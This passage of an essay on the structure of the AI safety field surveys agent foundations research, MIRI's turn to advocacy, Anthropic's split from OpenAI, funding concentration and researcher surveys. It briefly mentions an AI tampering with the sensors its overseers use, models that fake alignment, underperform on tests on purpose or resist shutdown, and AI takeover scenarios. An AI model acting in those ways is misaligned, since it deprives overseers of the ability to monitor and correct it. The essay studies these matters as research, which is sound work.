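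Those guesses can go out of date. In the same month that the Treasury Secretary ruled out a pause, Bores and four other legislators wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. All five had already sponsored AI safety laws, so they were not typical politicians. But a specialist who avoided talking about a slowdown to keep their trust would have been more cautious than they were.

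## Researchers who kept to agent foundations

A rule that developers must show their models are safe works only if somebody can judge the evidence. Researchers in agent foundations ask how people could have good reason to trust a system smarter than themselves. Abram Demski, who worked on this question at MIRI until 2024, calls his research programme "tiling agents".

Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, describes two forms of the problem. In the first, an AI system that can rewrite itself or build a successor has to judge whether to trust the result. Its designers want its safety properties to survive each change, though almost everything else may differ. In the second, people have to decide whether to trust an AI. Nobody can predict in detail what a more intelligent system will do, so trust has to rest on general principles, such as an understanding of its goals. A beginner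 can't predict a chess program's moves but can still expect it to win, knowing that it picks them for that purpose.

A simple case shows why such trust is hard to prove. Suppose an AI acts only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. It designs a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The original cannot check all of the successor's actions in advance, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe.

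Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, prevents this. It shows that if a set of axioms proves the statement "if these axioms prove P, then P is true", the axioms also prove P. Let P be "this action is safe". Axioms that proved the statement for every possible action would therefore prove every action safe, including catastrophic ones. The original could trust a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor could trust only one with still weaker axioms. Demski's research looks for other conditions that would justify trust.

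No current AI system chooses its actions this way, and sceptics doubt that findings about such idealised cases carry over to real systems.

### MIRI gives up on the research

MIRI did much to make agent foundations prominent when the field was small. Yudkowsky and two co-founders started the organisation in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment in about 2003. It made agent foundations its main research focus in 2013, but moved towards work that involved more engineering in 2017. By December 2020 Soares thought this newer research had "largely failed", according to MIRI's strategy update (2024).

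In the update, MIRI gave two reasons for turning to policy and public communication in 2023. It had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. The public and policymakers had also taken the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. MIRI wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan looked worse.

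In June 2024 MIRI (2024) announced that its agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team but now doubted that it could produce significant results soon enough. MIRI's leaders considered changing the team's focus or sponsoring it as a separate group, but decided against both. Lack of money doesn't seem to have forced the decision, since at the end of the year MIRI (2024) expected to have $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years.

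Some readers found the decision odd, and one asked why an organisation that wanted a pause would stop supporting the research that a pause was meant to allow time for. Someone at MIRI replied that its leaders thought the research was worth having but were not hopeful enough about it to fund it themselves. Another reader had drafted an open letter against the decision but, after talking to the team, concluded that its members would be better off raising their own money than staying with an organisation that expected them to fail.

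Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, had objected to this kind of pessimism in the September 2023 forum debate about a pause. He described two futures for the AI safety community and admitted to exaggerating both. In one, it becomes the place where talented machine-learning researchers go to discuss and experiment with the newest models, and when the public demands regulation, many competent people are ready to help. In the other, it resembles the environmental movement, with a wider reach but a culture that drives away experts. Campaigners obstruct useful alignment research, and governments pass badly designed rules.

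Ngo thought an interest in technical problems had kept the community away from the second future. The community wasn't close to the first either, because its enthusiasts mostly discussed decision theory and agent foundations, not machine learning. He worried that some people now considered technical progress on alignment hopeless. He called that view unreasonable, since leading experts have often badly underestimated how fast scientific knowledge would grow.

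One participant replied that the pessimists expected powerful AI sooner, which left less time to solve alignment, and had not decided that the problem was too hard. MIRI's explanation mostly fits that reply. Ngo's historical argument is also weaker if the concern is lack of time, because experts can underestimate progress in AI capabilities as easily as progress in safety. If both go faster than expected, alignment may still be solved too late.

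### Who still does the work

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists eight people under agent foundations, including Demski and Alex Altair, but gives no FTE estimate for them. It does give FTE estimates for three closely related programmes, which the table compares with two kinds of experimental work.

| Research programme | Aim | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Tiling agents | Find when a system that modifies itself will keep its goals | 1–10 |
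| Natural abstractions | Explain how minds form concepts and whether different minds' concepts match | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Define mathematically what it means for a person and an AI to be aligned | 3 |
| Sparse coding | Split a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret | 50–100 |
| Capability evaluations | Test what models can do | 100 or more |

Arb's figures are rough because its reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. Some people also appear under more than one theoretical programme. McAleese's count of about eight FTEs supports the same conclusion, though a list of organisations can miss independent researchers. After leaving MIRI, Demski was out of work for more than a month, applied for grants and asked readers to fund him directly.

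The conferences are small too. Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* describes plans for a five-day meeting of about 35 people in Pittsburgh in March 2026. That same week, more than 200 researchers, policymakers and industry experts attended an alignment workshop in London, according to FAR.AI's *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). Iliad planned for 150 to 200 people at its August conference in Berkeley, which covered mathematical work on alignment more broadly and included agent foundations as one of several topics. New groups still form. Dellago's forum page has a notice for AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that plans to develop and test safeguards based on theory and is named after a mathematical model of an ideal agent.

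### Wentworth's case against the field

John Wentworth, who works on natural abstractions, thinks the field grew in the wrong direction. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compares most safety researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that is where he can see. He argues that they work on easy problems instead of those that could decide whether humanity survives.

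He explains this with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months working on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, sees that she has made no progress, and moves into governance. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help people judge their claims. He gets small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him, even though nobody can easily measure whether his work makes survival more likely. After many such careers, most of the people left in the field work on easy problems.

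Wentworth thinks a similar selection happens inside AI companies. A chief executive who wants to win the race also needs a safety strategy. One adviser thinks alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing, while another has views that could barely justify racing. The executive adopts the second adviser's views, and the company gradually changes them into something even more convenient.

A third newcomer, Carol, realises that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it. Its overseers would not see the failure, so they could not learn from it and try again. Carol wonders whether overseers could do without trustworthy sensors, has no idea where to begin, and returns to an easier problem. She may tell herself that her work will help with near-term AI, which can then solve the rest. More often, in Wentworth's view, she never asks whether her work helps with superintelligence,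 because the people around her treat it as useful.

He blames recruitment through effective altruist student clubs, which he thinks mostly attract students without the skill to make progress on the hardest problems. He would recruit people roughly as skilled technically as a physicist a few years past a doctorate, and have them form a mostly separate community.

The story of Alice and Bob describes a real risk, but healthy sciences also reward people who choose problems they can solve. Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could be the right ones, but he assumes they are not and refers readers to earlier posts for the argument. One hostile reviewer thought much of what Wentworth criticised was sensible prioritisation, and that he was wrong about the technical background of people in a major training programme. A more favourable reviewer found the account of Carol insightful but thought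 researchers could also do great work by following their curiosity.

Wentworth's account of Carol is harder to test. He writes that someone who avoids a hard problem will always find a rationalisation, and will find another if argued out of the first. On that view, a researcher with good reasons for choosing an easier problem would look just like one making excuses.

### The case for working on real models

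*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) argues that progress in aligning deep learning systems will probably come from experiments, because nearly all progress in deep learning, the method behind current AI, came that way, often "via dumb hacks and intuitions". The immediate target was Paul Christiano's mathematical research, but the argument applies at least as well to agent foundations. In the 2023 debate, Ngo similarly compared solving alignment without any AI experiments to asking medieval theologians to discover the correct theory of physics.

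Agent foundations has also produced little that engineers can apply to a model. MIRI judged in its strategy update that the whole field, including MIRI itself, had made little progress compared with what was needed. An employee commenting on a fundraising post by MIRI (2025) defended the former team, saying its ideas had become "foundational to discussions of agency". Both judgements can be right, since an idea can clarify a discussion without providing a method for training a safer system.

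Experimenters have much more to study than they did in 2013. Arb lists work on models that pretend to be aligned, deliberately do badly in tests or resist being shut down. *AI in 2025* calls the correlation between bad behaviours in current models the year's great safety discovery, and good news overall. One possible benefit is that a model with a hidden fault may also have faults that testers can see. It is hard to imagine anyone establishing the correlation by theory alone.

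According to the same review, though, current alignment methods are brittle, and models are not becoming much better at resisting attempts to make them misbehave. Most practical improvement comes from separate models that act as safeguards. Researchers in agent foundations could reasonably reply that they would expect this from a field that treats symptoms. A method that works on today's models may also fail once a system can outwit its overseers. That possibility is less remote than it was in 2013, since frontier companies now discuss precautions against recursive self-improvement.

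Experimenters have the better claim to progress so far, but the evidence does not show that experiments will be enough. Theory may need less time than MIRI's leaders feared if AI systems can do much of the mathematics. This is why the reader who drafted the open letter to MIRI wanted theoretical research kept ready.

### Independent critics or a closed circle

Agent foundations researchers disagree about important questions, even though they are a small group who meet at their own conferences and mostly publish on the same forums. MIRI's *July 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reports an exchange in which Wentworth guessed that he and Yudkowsky differed over whether AI systems would think in concepts similar to ours. Yudkowsky clarified that he did expect similar concepts in the parts of a system that make predictions. The question matters because researchers who could find familiar concepts inside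 a model might use them to direct its goals.

Members also criticise one another's research in public. Arb's list of critiques of natural abstractions includes work by Soares and by Alfred Harwood, whom Arb also lists as an agent foundations researcher. Max Harms proposed CAST, an approach to making AI accept correction, and later published *Serious Flaws in CAST*. MIRI included a staff member's dissent in its strategy update. The dissenter thought research was still MIRI's greater strength and wanted more experiments, with results aimed at regulators and company decision-makers. These are good signs, although most of the disagreements are about how to solve the problem, not whether superintelligence would be as dangerous as the camp believes.

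MIRI's willingness to abandon its own programme is also evidence against groupthink, at least among its leaders. The result still looks like a split, since MIRI, now devoted to advocacy, parted from the researchers who wanted to continue with theory.

The rest of the field may have been less independent in rejecting agent foundations. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* thought many people concluded that every similar approach was doomed when MIRI "essentially declared defeat". In another exchange, one participant cited the judgement of MIRI's leaders as a reason to doubt theoretical work. The other accepted that judgement of MIRI's own research but still had hopes for natural abstractions and other theories, and asked for arguments instead of an appeal to a trusted organisation. If many people deferred to MIRI, theory's low rank in a 2024 survey of the field partly reflects an information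 cascade, like the one with the marbles.

Criticism helps the field only if other researchers take it seriously. Wentworth told the people he criticised that they were not his intended audience, and apologised for being unfair to them. An organiser of the Iliad conference, which he had praised, shared some of his concerns but disliked being drawn into an "alignment culture war". The organiser called blanket dismissals silly and defended research on interpretability and debate. The separate community that Wentworth wants would still need links to the rest of the field, as in Zollman's model. Some links already exist, since Coefficient Giving and the UK's AI Security Institute fund both the learning-theoretic agenda and experimental work.

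The camp's predictions would test its independence better than its tone does. Its members could predict which experimental methods will fail on the next generation of models, and how. If they were right more often than the people using those methods, the field would have good reason to listen. A prediction that every current method will fail on superintelligence is much less useful, because nobody can check it until the danger has arrived.

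Newcomers could provide another test. Wentworth says that physicists who understand the hard problems tend to immediately see ways to approach them, but his example is the crowd at Iliad, who had chosen to attend a conference on theory. It would be more informative to explain the goal of alignment to physicists who had never read the forums and ask which problems they considered central. If they chose the same ones as Wentworth, that would independently support his view. If newcomers reached it only after months among people who already held it, copying would be the more likely explanation.

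Demski's experience suggests that isolation has already harmed research. Some of MIRI's research was secret, and he came to believe that the lack of outside feedback had slowed it significantly, though some colleagues disagreed. He has since opened some of his research calls to the public.

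## What divided the field and what still ties it together

Agent foundations was already declining before the growth in AI safety that McAleese measured between 2022 and 2025. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dated list of 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, places the decline in 2020 and 2021, when large neural networks drew researchers and donors towards experiments. The list covers recent years in much more detail than early ones, so a falling count is better evidence of a real change than a rising count, which could simply reflect the fuller coverage.

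People in the field often date its divisions later than this. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Tegmark wrote that the community had "increasingly split into two camps" in recent years, one that wants to race to superintelligence safely and one that does not want to race. There are at least four possible explanations besides growth, the obvious one, and each implies a different date for the split.

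| Possible main cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Sheer size | Few lasting divisions while the field is small, and more as it grows |
| Specialisation | A camp forms once funders start paying for a separate career |
| Company pay and shares | Insiders and outsiders drift apart as the companies become more valuable |
| Policy choices after ChatGPT | A sudden division in 2023 over what governments should do |
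| Shorter timelines (expecting powerful AI sooner) | People divide as some of them conclude that it is near, whatever the size of the field |

### Divisions in a small field

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, traces the trouble to about 2015. In the first part of *What just happened?*, his 2026 history of the field, he describes how Elon Musk and Sam Altman responded to warnings about advanced AI by founding OpenAI to develop it openly. The people giving the warnings had wanted close to the opposite.

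Researchers also divided over methods. The second part of *What just happened?* describes a shift, at around the same time, towards what Paul Christiano called prosaic AI, meaning powerful AI built without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. Christiano wanted to find ways to align such systems, but MIRI thought aligning them was probably infeasible. Researchers disagreed about timelines too. In 2019 Jan Leike told DeepMind's safety team that he expected human-level AI in about six years, and Ngo recalls that almost nobody else at the company was sympathetic except Shane Legg, one of its founders.

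The field rarely discussed its doubts about the companies in public. Ngo blames an extreme fear of criticising powerful people, and he can find no critical statement about OpenAI from Christiano's time there. While writing the history, he discovered that he had once strongly downvoted a post on this subject. He thinks he was scared that the community would alienate OpenAI. Some of today's division may therefore be old disagreement that people are now willing to express.

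Ngo argues that the alignment community did a great deal to speed up AI, and his memories may fit that argument too neatly. Wei Dai, another early member, objected that the history gave too little weight to MIRI's own mistakes, such as a plan to build self-improving AI with a small team. But the story of the downvote is easier to believe because it reflects badly on Ngo.

### How Anthropic began

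The founders of Anthropic left OpenAI at the end of 2020, when the field was probably smaller than the roughly 400 people McAleese counted in 2022. A Wall Street Journal account by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, republished by To Vima, starts in 2016 in a San Francisco house that Dario Amodei shared with his sister Daniela and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky, who ran the philanthropy that became Open Philanthropy. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, often visited. Brockman thought AI developers should tell the whole American public what was coming, while Dario Amodei preferred to tell the government first.

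Amodei joined OpenAI that year. In 2017 he hired an adviser who suggested that OpenAI could help AI companies and governments coordinate. Brockman saw this as a way to raise money by selling artificial general intelligence to governments, including rival nuclear powers. Amodei thought that was close to treason and considered resigning.

Other quarrels were about power and credit. In 2018 Dario Amodei agreed to stay if Altman kept Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, from running the organisation. He then learned that Altman had told both men they could fire him if he did a bad job. The Amodeis kept Brockman off the language-model project, even though Altman lobbied for him. In early 2020 Altman accused them of plotting against him, which they denied. By the end of the year Dario Amodei would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and said he could not work with Brockman.

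In his last weeks at OpenAI, Dario Amodei wrote a memo about two kinds of AI company. A market company tries to improve the world by selling useful products, while a public-good company does safety research and deals with the dangers of AI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. He, his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues then left OpenAI.

The field's size cannot explain this split, which began among people who had shared a house or spent their evenings there, and their closeness did not hold them together. *Hot take*, a forum post complaining that the movement is too sectarian, mentions a less charitable reading, in which safety was a rationalisation for founders who wanted to get rich. Their later wealth does not prove this, because nobody could have counted on it in 2020. The memo suggests that they did have a different idea of what an AI company was for,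 even if they also wanted to run one.

The departure of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI did not at first split the field into rival camps, although it did create a rival company. The two companies still had a lot in common. Ngo points out that alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all built larger language models and then trained them with human feedback. Much of the safety community also supported Anthropic and encouraged engineers to apply there.

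### The debates of 2021

In autumn 2021, MIRI's staff held a long series of written debates with other researchers and published the logs. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* names participants from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, Christiano's Alignment Research Center and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The debates began with how hard alignment is and, according to MIRI's index, moved on to whether AI would improve gradually and whether early prototypes would have little impact.

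This matters for strategy because if AI improves gradually, researchers can study how weak systems fail before strong ones arrive, which favours experiments inside the companies. If ability jumps suddenly, the first serious failure could leave no chance to try again. Ngo, who took part, now thinks events have vindicated Christiano, who expected a much slower rise than Yudkowsky originally predicted.

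The debaters already named positions after the people who held them. In one transcript, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether the abilities of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, supported Christiano's view. Yudkowsky called them some evidence for "the Dario viewpoint", which he considered close to Christiano's. The Alignment Newsletter's summary, *Disagreements between alignment "optimists" and "pessimists"*, appeared in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT. People in the field would still recognise the labels in its headline.

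The basic disagreement about how hard alignment is, and some of the differences in where people worked, came before most of the growth. But the two sides still thought it worth spending weeks trying to change each other's minds, so they were hardly separate communities.

### What changed after ChatGPT

Governance fits the specialisation explanation best. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that governance grants rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. This comparison leaves out the $55 million over five years that Open Philanthropy committed in 2019 to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Governance specialists therefore had a large employer three years before ChatGPT, and the later boom expanded an existing career.

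The same list records 24 new organisations in 2024, more than in any other year. Many were small technical groups specialising in subjects such as interpretability, security or evaluations. They needed a larger field to supply staff and money, but they did not bring a new strategy or each form a separate camp.

Public attention better explains the pause campaigners. Before ChatGPT, few politicians would have listened to a proposal to halt AI, so researchers could work together even if they disagreed about one. When an open letter called for a pause in March 2023, they had to decide whether to sign. PauseAI began two months later. MIRI turned to advocacy the same year, partly because it thought too little time was left for research. That reason also supports the timelines explanation.

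Company pay came too late to create the camps, since the largest packages date from 2025 and Anthropic's shares began trading only in November 2026. Money could still have deepened the division by making it costlier for insiders to leave and easier for outsiders to distrust them.

These causes cannot be fully separated by date, because ChatGPT brought recruits, money, political attention and shorter timelines within a few months. But even if the field had stayed at 400 people, it would have had to decide what to ask of governments in 2023, and it already contained people who would have given opposite answers. Growth probably mattered more afterwards, when it gave each side enough colleagues and jobs to work without the other.

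### A few donors

Most of the field still depends on a few funders. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026, updated 1 November) gives the following estimates.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
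| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| Six smaller funders | About $32 million | About $93 million |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving's share would fall from nearly three quarters to just over half. The figures are rough because Coefficient's billion also covers catastrophic risks other than AI, and some money appears twice because one funder gave it to another.

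Counting funds also overstates the number of independent donors. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz provide most of Coefficient's money. Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn, the fund's original donor, supplied the rest. Both men support Lightcone Commons, a new system in which donors share a panel of evaluators.

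*A genealogy of AI safety* concludes that government money overtook philanthropy in about 2023. That is doubtful. The public and private grants it lists for 2024 to mid-2026 total about $335 million, but according to Manifund, a single Coefficient fund for AI gave $324 million in 2025 alone. Governments have become important funders, but the list evidently omits a lot of private money.

Donors want different things. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI, while the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in a company that such rules would restrict. Astralis refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees. Lightcone Commons has recruited evaluators with different views, including Yudkowsky, Soares, Ngo and Mowshowitz, to assess the same applications.

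Pause campaigners get much less from these donors than researchers do. PauseAI needed $300,000 a year to survive, and Coefficient expected to give away more than 3,000 times that amount in 2026. The company that manages the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants also says it does not want to fund work likely to inflame public debate about AI. That rule could exclude angrier campaigning, depending on how the company applies it.

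A funder can also penalise individuals for what they say. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew its recommendation to fund John Wentworth, an agent foundations researcher, because it found some of his public statements objectionable. Manifund does not describe the statements, so the decision may have had nothing to do with his criticism of the field. Even so, researchers with few other sources of income will notice that a colleague lost a recommendation over public statements.

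### Training, offices and meetings

The same few organisations train many of the people who end up in different camps. One is MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors and has contributed to about 185 papers. Mentors in such fellowships often work at universities, companies and nonprofits, so a fellow can meet people from several kinds of employer before choosing one.

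BlueDot now does more than run courses. Its chief executive says it has raised $71 million, including a three-year grant of $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving. By November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, nearly all of them that year. It has also taken over Coefficient's programme for people changing careers, and is building a campus in San Francisco for more than 200 people. A newcomer could soon take a BlueDot course, live on a BlueDot grant and work in a BlueDot building, partly at Coefficient's expense. This would help people from different camps get to know one another, but it would also expose them to the same early influences, as the copying answer predicts.

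Shared offices already have this double effect. Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford house people from many organisations, and some critics use the buildings' names as shorthand for a set of opinions.

The Centre for Effective Altruism's invitation-only summit for leaders of the field, the Summit on Existential Security, drew a similar complaint in 2026. A critic said the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with certain ideas, given them memos promoting those ideas, and then polled them. One of the people behind the poll replied that attendees had voted on which memos to feature, and that many had probably answered the poll before reading any. Another commenter suggested judging such a meeting by whether it included the strongest critics from each of five circles, among them MIRI, PauseAI and Anthropic, and guessed that the summit would get a middling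 score.

### People who move, and what they carry

Employees often take ideas with them when they change jobs. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where most senior researchers thought AI had to learn by acting in an environment. He argued that language already contains much of what people know about the world. Ngo credits him with getting DeepMind to make a serious effort on large language models, and Irving then led work there on training them with human feedback. Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and later joined Anthropic.

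This kind of movement helps companies learn from one another, but what Irving brought also sped up the race. In Zollman's models, sharing evidence helps because the researchers all want the same answer. Companies that share a method for building more powerful AI may all get better at building it without getting better at judging whether they should.

*What holds AI safety together*, by social science doctoral students at Columbia University, measures how much these movers matter. The students chose 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, and mapped who had written with whom. Over 95% of the authors belong to one network, in which a chain of co-authors connects any two people. This is weak evidence of unity, because a single joint paper can connect two groups that otherwise never work together.

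A stronger finding is that authors who listed different employers on different papers make up fewer than 10% of the total but over 60% of the top quarter when authors are ranked by how often they lie on the shortest chain between two others. Most had changed jobs in mid-career, and many had moved between universities and companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers, but elite universities were more central, which suggests that company researchers write mainly with their own colleagues. The students compare the field to a "trading zone", where institutions exchange knowledge, money and computing power but keep their autonomy.

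The sample has limits. The students used expert reading lists to find the papers that practitioners consider essential, but several readers thought 200 papers was far too few. Fellows at programmes such as MATS may list their university as their employer, which would make universities look more central than they are. The students left out citations because people also cite work they reject, which makes citations harder to interpret. Above all, a map of research papers hardly covers campaigners or lobbyists.

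Two larger studies cover the gap between AI safety and AI ethics, not the camps within AI safety. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) examined 3,555 papers and found shared concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields, and concluded that the connection depends on a few people. But the figure was still 53% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Most of that concentration would therefore exist without any divide, because a few authors have very many co-authors.

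### Separate communities or branches of one

Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces AI safety to two linked networks, one around Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong and the other around effective altruism and Open Philanthropy. Insiders still disagree about whether the two belong together. In one forum exchange, a participant objected to grouping MIRI and Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, with Constellation and Open Philanthropy. Another compared the objection to a Protestant insisting that Episcopalians and Baptists have nothing in common.

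Company safety researchers and governance specialists are branches of one community, although company researchers publish mostly among themselves. The two groups share funders and training programmes with each other and with the technical nonprofits, and people can move between them without giving up their careers. Carlsmith moved to Anthropic, for example, and in July 2026 Michael Belinsky left Schmidt Sciences, where he ran the AI safety programme, for the OpenAI Foundation.

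Agent foundations is more detached. It has its own conferences and few jobs, but it still shares some donors with the rest of the field, and its researchers argue with everyone else on the same forums.

Pause campaigners come closest to being a separate community. Many of their leaders and ideas came from the older network, but they now recruit from the general public, receive little of the field's funding and publish few research papers that could link them to the other groups. Their separation is also the most recent, and it resulted more from choices made in 2023 than from the field's size.

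## How much views differ within camps and between them

Camps with separate jobs, donors and meetings could still hold much the same range of opinions. To find out whether they do, a survey has to separate within-camp variety from between-camp variety. Statisticians can do this with variance, which is the average squared distance of people's answers from the overall average. For camps of equal size:

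total variance = average variance within camps + variance of the camp averages

If the camps differ in size, larger ones count for more in both terms.

Suppose four camps of equal size estimate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. Their averages are 10%, 30%, 50% and 90%, and each camp has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 10 percentage points, so the variance within each camp is 100. The overall average is 45%, and the camp averages are 35, 15, 5 and 45 points from it. The squares of those distances average 875, which is the variance between camps. The total variance is therefore 975, and about 90% of it comes from differences between camps.

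Now suppose all four camps average 45%, but members of each camp differ far more from one another, with a standard deviation of about 31 points. The total variance is again 975, but all of it comes from differences within camps.

| | First field | Second field |
|---|---|---|
| Camp averages | 10%, 30%, 50%, 90% | 45% in every camp |
| Standard deviation in each camp | 10 points | About 31 points |
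| Variance within camps | 100 | 975 |
| Variance between camps | 875 | 0 |
| Total variance | 975 | 975 |

A survey that pooled everyone's answers would show the same average and spread for both fields. But the first field looks like the splitting answer, in which growth produced several uniform circles, and the second looks like mixing or labelling. Researchers can distinguish the two only if the survey records each person's camp.

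Even a perfect split of the variance into within-camp and between-camp parts would not measure groupthink. Ten surveyors who measure the same plot of land separately will report nearly the same length because they are all roughly right. Conversely, the members of a safety team might give estimates from 5% to 80% on an anonymous form but never mention the difference in a meeting, so the team's decisions would not benefit from the range of views.

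A camp will also look more varied than it is if people guess or read the question in different ways. Some of the variety within a camp may therefore be noise, so low variety is fairly strong evidence of agreement.

### Estimates from 2020 and 2021

The best data for separating disagreement within camps from disagreement between them come from before the field's growth. For *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Bensinger (2021) sent a survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. One question was how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Among the 44 people who replied, the median answer was 30% and the mean was about 40%.

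Bensinger published the anonymised answers, and 27 respondents had named their employer.

| Employer | Respondents | Average | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 66% and 98% |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39% | 15% and 63% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 35% | 6% and 50% |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 10 | 27% | 10% and 56% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 21% | 2% and 30% |

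The total variance of these 27 answers is 722, of which 61% is between employers. Nearly all of this between-employer variance comes from MIRI. Without MIRI's five respondents, the total falls to 337, and only 11% of it is between employers. The remaining differences between employers could be due to chance, since randomly assigning the same 22 answers to groups of these sizes would put about 14% of the variance between groups on average.

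In 2021, every estimate from MIRI was higher than any from the other four organisations. Among those four, knowing where someone worked was almost no help in predicting their estimate. The field was small but already had one distinctive circle, and the rest of it looked more like the second made-up field than the first.

The type of work people did mattered even less. The 26 respondents who had done only technical research averaged 42%, and the ten who had done only governance or strategy work averaged 32%. But opinions varied widely within both groups, with standard deviations of more than 27 points, so the gap accounts for only 3% of the variance, about as much as chance would produce. If governance specialists and technical researchers now hold different views about risk, the difference arose after 2021 or was too small for this survey to detect.

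These results have serious weaknesses. Only 38% of the people contacted replied, and 17 of the 44 respondents did not name an employer. Bensinger worked at MIRI and was known to consider the risk high, which may have influenced who replied and what they wrote. Many respondents described their numbers as unstable, and one had spent about three minutes on theirs. Such hasty answers make views within each organisation look more varied than they are.

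Results also depended heavily on whom a survey reached and how it asked the question. A survey of 75 safety and governance researchers in August 2020 found a median risk of only 10%, even though it counted catastrophes from deliberate misuse, which Bensinger's question left out. Of the 43 respondents who named an employer, one worked at MIRI. The small number of MIRI respondents cannot explain the whole gap, because Bensinger's respondents from the other named organisations still had a median of 26%. The 2020 survey also offered fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

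The 2020 survey is more useful on how people expected a catastrophe to happen. Its organisers asked respondents to assume that AI had caused one, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and a category for anything else. The scenarios included a single superintelligent system taking over, many systems gradually gaining influence, war and misuse. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 89% of respondents thought at least two of the scenarios unlikely. Since joining the field, more than two thirds had lowered their estimate for its best-known scenario, the single superintelligence.

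Researchers already disagreed widely in 2020 about the size and nature of the danger. Growth therefore did not create the field's range of views, contrary to the mixing answer, though it might have widened that range.

### Seventeen conversations

Surveys of probabilities can miss disagreements about what to do. *Big Picture AI Safety* interviewed 17 experts and asked them to answer from their own understanding rather than defer to others' opinions. This should have reduced the copying that makes a field's agreement look better supported than it is.

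The experts often disagreed even about popular ideas. Six named mechanistic interpretability as one of the most valuable research directions, but two thought poorly of it. Seven wanted regulation, and two said explicitly that they were not enthusiastic about it. Three favoured slowing AI development, and one opposed it. Four expected progress to become extremely fast once AI could do AI research, while one thought that unlikely.

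Some disagreements were about the risk itself, not just tactics. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1% and worried more about extreme inequality becoming permanent. Alex Turner thought that many assumptions behind the usual takeover story no longer held, because language models usually understand what people want. He also rejected a pause, which he saw as a panicked response to baseless technical arguments.

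People with different strategies could also agree. Elmore, the pause campaigner, and Ngo, then at OpenAI, both thought improving society's understanding of AI was more reliable than working behind the scenes.

The counts are minimums because the interviewer did not raise every topic with every person, so someone not counted as supporting regulation may not have discussed it. The interviews also cannot show how common any opinion was, because they covered only seventeen people, chosen partly for their diversity. They do show that a person could reject the takeover story or a pause and still count as an expert in the field.

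### What researchers think their colleagues believe

Psychologists call a misjudged consensus of the kind Schanck described pluralistic ignorance. The best-known demonstration is Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller's 1993 study of Princeton University students. As *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) describes it, students rated themselves as less comfortable with drinking on campus than they thought the average student was. Students cannot all be less comfortable than average, so many must have misread their peers.

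When Prentice and Miller asked about a campus ban on beer kegs, students who mistakenly thought their own view was unusual were less willing to act on it and felt more alienated from the university. *Coevolutionary Dynamics of Actions and Opinions in Social Networks* (2022) adds that, over a few months, male students tended to change their private attitudes to match the drinking culture. A misjudged consensus can therefore become a real one. If that happened in an AI safety camp, a later survey would find sincere agreement but wouldn't show how it arose.

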